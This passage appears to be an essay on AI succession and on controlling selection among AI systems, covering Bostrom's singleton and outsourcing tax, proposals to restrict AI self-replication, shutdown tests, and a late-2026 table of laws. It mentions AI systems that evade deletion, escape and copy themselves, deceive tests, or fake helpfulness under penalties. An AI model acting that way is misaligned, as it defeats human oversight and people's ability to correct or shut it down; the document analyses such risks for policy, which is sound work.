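Some critics would refuse even a successor that passed every test. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects a better AI heir in favour of humanity's actual descendants, even if they spread over the planets more slowly and produce less total value. Most people feel this way about their families, and few would think better of a father who swapped his son for a more gifted boy. One objection is that anyone who approves of apes having evolved into humans should also approve of a faster simulation of the same process. But the apes had time to raise each generation, while a fast handover would happen to living people who have not agreed to it.

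Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. They would consider a successor only if something like an incurable virus pushed humanity to the brink of extinction. The successor might then pass on some of what people had valued.

The weakest step in the successionist case is from the claim that machines would be better than people to the claim that they should replace people. Being kinder and happier than the people next door doesn't give someone a right to their house. *Alignment and succession* imagines an engineered forest with fruit on the trees, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, no biting insects, and bears that never attack anyone. Its author would love such a forest but would not want it to replace every natural one.

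Forethought suggests a bargain along these lines, in which present human values govern the surrounding region of space and distant regions go to whatever is best. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If people kept the solar system, even a successor civilisation that wanted to use every star would lose at most a hundred-billionth of them. Someone who believes in worthy successors therefore has very little reason to want people gone. This bargain would marginalise people, but much of Bostrom's objection to that would disappear if the successors were conscious and still played.

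Even a convinced successionist should not simply accept the outcome of selection. AI systems could spread because they win customers, evade deletion or seize land, yet be neither conscious nor kind. To get a worthy successor, somebody would have to control which systems multiply, just as they would to protect people.

### Changing who is fit

Laws and institutions partly determine who is fit, so people could control selection by changing the rules. Bostrom rejected the idea that protecting eudaemonic agents would mean helping the weak, because whether they were weak would depend on those rules.

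Bostrom considered two ways to intervene. The first is to stop dangerous variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copies of software practically exact, and engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine. But these measures deal only with random mistakes. Even without a copying error, an upload might learn something, grow up, or combine modules from several minds, and become a fierce competitor with no interest in love or play. Preventing this might require a society that banned experiments and never changed, which he thought undesirable in itself.

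Prevention would also come too late. Some people alive now would surely make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure if that helped them multiply. For prevention to work, such people would have to disappear from the population, and he could see no ethical way to achieve that. He was willing to ban particular dangers, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, but only as a supplement.

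The other way to change the outcome is to let competitors exist but change which behavior is rewarded. Bostrom did not want to reshape every niche, because he thought many minds without consciousness would be harmless and some would be useful, as other species are to people. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might increase the resources available to eudaemonic agents. He cared more about protecting the total resources those agents had than protecting their share of the whole.

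His main example was a tax on outsourcing, which means renting standard modules instead of using one's own mind. Suppose a whole mind does either of two jobs for $100, while rented modules do the first for $90 and the second for $30. A ban on outsourcing would prevent both savings. A $20 tax on each outsourced job would raise the cost of using modules to $110 and $50, so the whole mind would keep the first job and the modules would still do the second. The government could then spend the $20 it collected on subsidies for whole minds.

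The tax has to keep up with technology. If modules become able to do the first job for $50, they will win it despite the $20 tax. A government could raise the tax, or let the modules take the job and pay a larger subsidy. The same reasoning applies to people who compete with AI systems for work, except that people could also live on the subsidy without doing the work.

### Why not leave it to the market?

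Bostrom gave three reasons why a way of life might need a subsidy even though people who value it can spend their own money on it.

Property might not be safe, since more productive competitors could seize it or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Even if all existing property were secure, nobody yet owns most of space, and the fastest competitors would get there first.

Values might not last either. If 2 percent of eudaemonic agents lose their interest in love and play in each generation, and nobody moves the other way, about half will remain after 34 generations. Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" to slow this down. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the earlier self would not have approved. But a pact protects only those who sign it, and an upload that wanted to compete harder would have no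 reason to sign one.

The third reason is the free-rider problem. Suppose a million people would each gain $20 worth of satisfaction from knowing that minds capable of joy will still exist in the distant future, and that a fund to ensure this costs $5 million. If each gave $5, everyone would be better off. But each can see that withholding their own $5 will make no difference, so the fund may never get started. Governments solve the same problem when they pay for lighthouses and national parks out of taxes.

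This third reason seems weaker when applied to living people than to a distant ideal. Someone who could lose their food and home has a strong private reason to protect them. But one person can do little to change the law, so people would still have to organise.

### Does it take a singleton?

A country that taxed its most productive minds would still have to compete with countries that didn't. Bostrom thought governments that expected to fall behind might drop their protections before it happened. He concluded that only a singleton could keep such policies in place.

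Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory effectively. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise kept out of sight. He thought a moral code could also qualify. If its followers favoured one another and could tell who was following it, outsiders would gain by joining, until everyone had joined.

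Sutton starts from the premise that no central power coordinates the world. He and Bostrom therefore largely agree that humans may not keep control of such a world, but differ over what to do about it. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton sees many calls for AI safety as calls for centralised control and urges people to resist them. He thinks central authorities would abuse their power or bring "sclerotic friction" into people's lives, and prefers cooperation among many independent parties.

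Bostrom himself described the danger of a bad singleton. When one state goes bad today, rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and inventions from elsewhere may reach it. Its citizens can also see that people abroad live better. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, which might last forever if it had good enough surveillance and control over people's minds. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. That trend has not been steady, however. Since 1945, many empires have broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193.

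It is also doubtful that changing the outcome would require a singleton. Suppose a coalition with 90 percent of the world's output protects people and grows by 3 percent a year, while the remaining countries don't and grow by 5 percent. These holdouts overtake the coalition after about 114 years. If machines raise the two growth rates to 30 and 50 percent, they overtake it after only about 15 years. But if the coalition refuses to trade with the holdouts, and this cuts their growth to 30 percent, they never catch up. A coalition that large could bear the loss of trade better than the holdouts could, as long as its members stay united.

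Protecting people may also reduce output less than the argument assumes. Cropland covers about an eighth of the world's land outside Antarctica. In the earlier illustration, where output depends on a fixed resource with an exponent of 0.4, an economy that kept its machines off an eighth of the land would produce about 5 percent less. That loss would happen once, while a policy that slowed growth would put a country further behind every year. A government worried about rivals should therefore prefer reserving a fixed amount of land and energy for people to slowing down all its machines.

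Past treaties give some support to the idea that partial coordination can work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has nearly eliminated the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government, partly by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than half a century later only nine have them. The record on biological weapons is worse, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

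AI falls somewhere between these cases. The data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide, but a finished model can fit on a few disks. One violator could also do more damage than a factory that kept making a banned refrigerant, because a model can be copied many times. Treaties would therefore probably slow selection among AI systems without stopping it. Over millions of years, a delay would not solve the problem, as Bostrom might point out. But he acknowledged that promoting a singleton now could increase the risk of permanent worldwide oppression. Until there is much better evidence that nothing less than a singleton would work, a treaty seems less risky, even if it might fail in a century, because nobody could remove such a world power.

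### Restricting AI replication

The most specific proposals concern AI systems that could evolve outside human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to restrict how such systems copy themselves, what they pass on and which ones succeed. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives the details. An AI system would need a person's approval to deploy itself or move to a computer of its own. Developers would record and review the origins of adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) and merges (combinations of several models). Regular tests for deception would make deceptive systems less likely to spread. Müller and colleagues also want licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

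Above all, they want people to keep central control over AI reproduction, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that this control "needs to be absolute and complete". They argue that partial control favours whatever can escape it. Medicine has rarely met that standard. Boudry pointed out in Quillette that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Anyone can already download a capable AI model and copy it, and no authority could find all the copies.

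Partial control can still be worth having. Antibiotics have saved an enormous number of lives even though they favour resistant bacteria. In the earlier model of docile and pushy AI, catching only about 9 percent of the pushy systems in each generation was enough, unless those systems learned to hide. So the proposals to trace and test variants may matter more than the demand for complete control.

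Rana and Singh think regulators cannot enforce any of this until they can tell when a system has become able to evolve. They cite Continual Harness, a method by which an AI agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. Checking the model before release would miss changes of that kind. They want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of instructions, memories, tools and model merges, and to observe firm limits before release:

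- An agent may not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant must carry a digital signature, and its developer must be able to revoke it.
- Agents must run in isolated environments, with an independent log of risky actions.
- Developers must test in advance that people can still shut the agent down in unfamiliar conditions.

They call for measurable thresholds, but most items on this list are simple prohibitions or duties. Epidemiologists use a measure that might help, the average number of new infections each case causes. Suppose 1,000 AI agents escape and each leaves 0.8 working copies, on average, before somebody deletes it. The outbreak dies out after about 5,000 agents, including the first 1,000. If each leaves 1.2 copies, the fiftieth round of copying alone produces about nine million agents. A regulator could require evidence that this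 average would stay well below 1 if an agent escaped, although evolution might raise it later.

Müller and colleagues base their call for early action on the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further and hold that policy should respond to the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio wording does not require that, because measures must still be cost-effective. Lineage records and shutdown tests probably are, since they would be useful even if AI never went feral. A ban on open models would be harder to justify on this basis, because many people benefit from them. Badly designed controls can also backfire. In Lo and Zhao's model, heavy penalties favour AI systems that fake helpfulness.

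### Land, energy and legal standing

Restrictions on copying would do little for people who lost their livelihoods to perfectly obedient machines. Reserving some of what people need for their own use would be a more direct remedy.

Such a reserve can be simple. Since 1973 British Columbia has kept about 4.6 million hectares in an Agricultural Land Reserve, where owners may generally build only what serves farming. The province meant to protect farmland from suburbs, but the rule also keeps out data centres, and it works without anyone having to prove who or what is behind a purchase.

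Denying AI systems legal standing would, alone, be a weaker barrier. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood, so an AI system cannot own land there in its own name. But a company can own land and let an AI system make all its decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might even allow a company with no human members. Reserving land for people would therefore require regulating how it is used as well as who owns it. Excluding AI from ownership also conflicts with Assadi's plan to make human property safer by giving AI systems property of their own.

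The details would also affect which people multiplied. Suppose 600 people share a reserve of 1,200 hectares, or two hectares each. Half of the couples have four children and half have two, so the next generation numbers 900. If children inherit only their parents' land, those from large families have one hectare each and the others still have two. If officials divide the land equally again, everybody gets 1.33 hectares, so children from large families gain land and those from small families lose it. A trait or custom that led to large families would spread more easily under equal division, at least once land became scarce enough to limit how many children people could raise.

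The table shows the state of the law in late 2026. Most existing measures have other purposes, and none provides nearly as much control as Müller and colleagues want.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human approval before AI copies or deploys itself | No general requirement in the EU or the United States. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks, and its preamble mentions self-replication |
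| Lineage records | Partial. The AI Act requires technical documents for many general-purpose models, but no full history of every variant |
| Reports of lost control | California has required large developers to report certain serious incidents since January 2026 |
| Licence before release | None for AI models in general in the EU or the United States. China reviews many public chatbots, mainly for their content |
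| No legal personhood for AI | Law in a few American states |
| Land for people | No reserve aimed at AI, though farmland protection can have the same effect |
| Energy for people | Partial. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new users, such as data centres, in an emergency |
| Tax on AI to favour people | No general tax of this kind in the EU or the United States |

Existing taxes often favour machines over workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent, but software and equipment at about 5 percent. Suppose an employee and a machine each cost $100 a day before tax. At rates of 25 and 5 percent, the employee costs $125 and the machine $105, so the employer buys the machine even though it is no better at the job.
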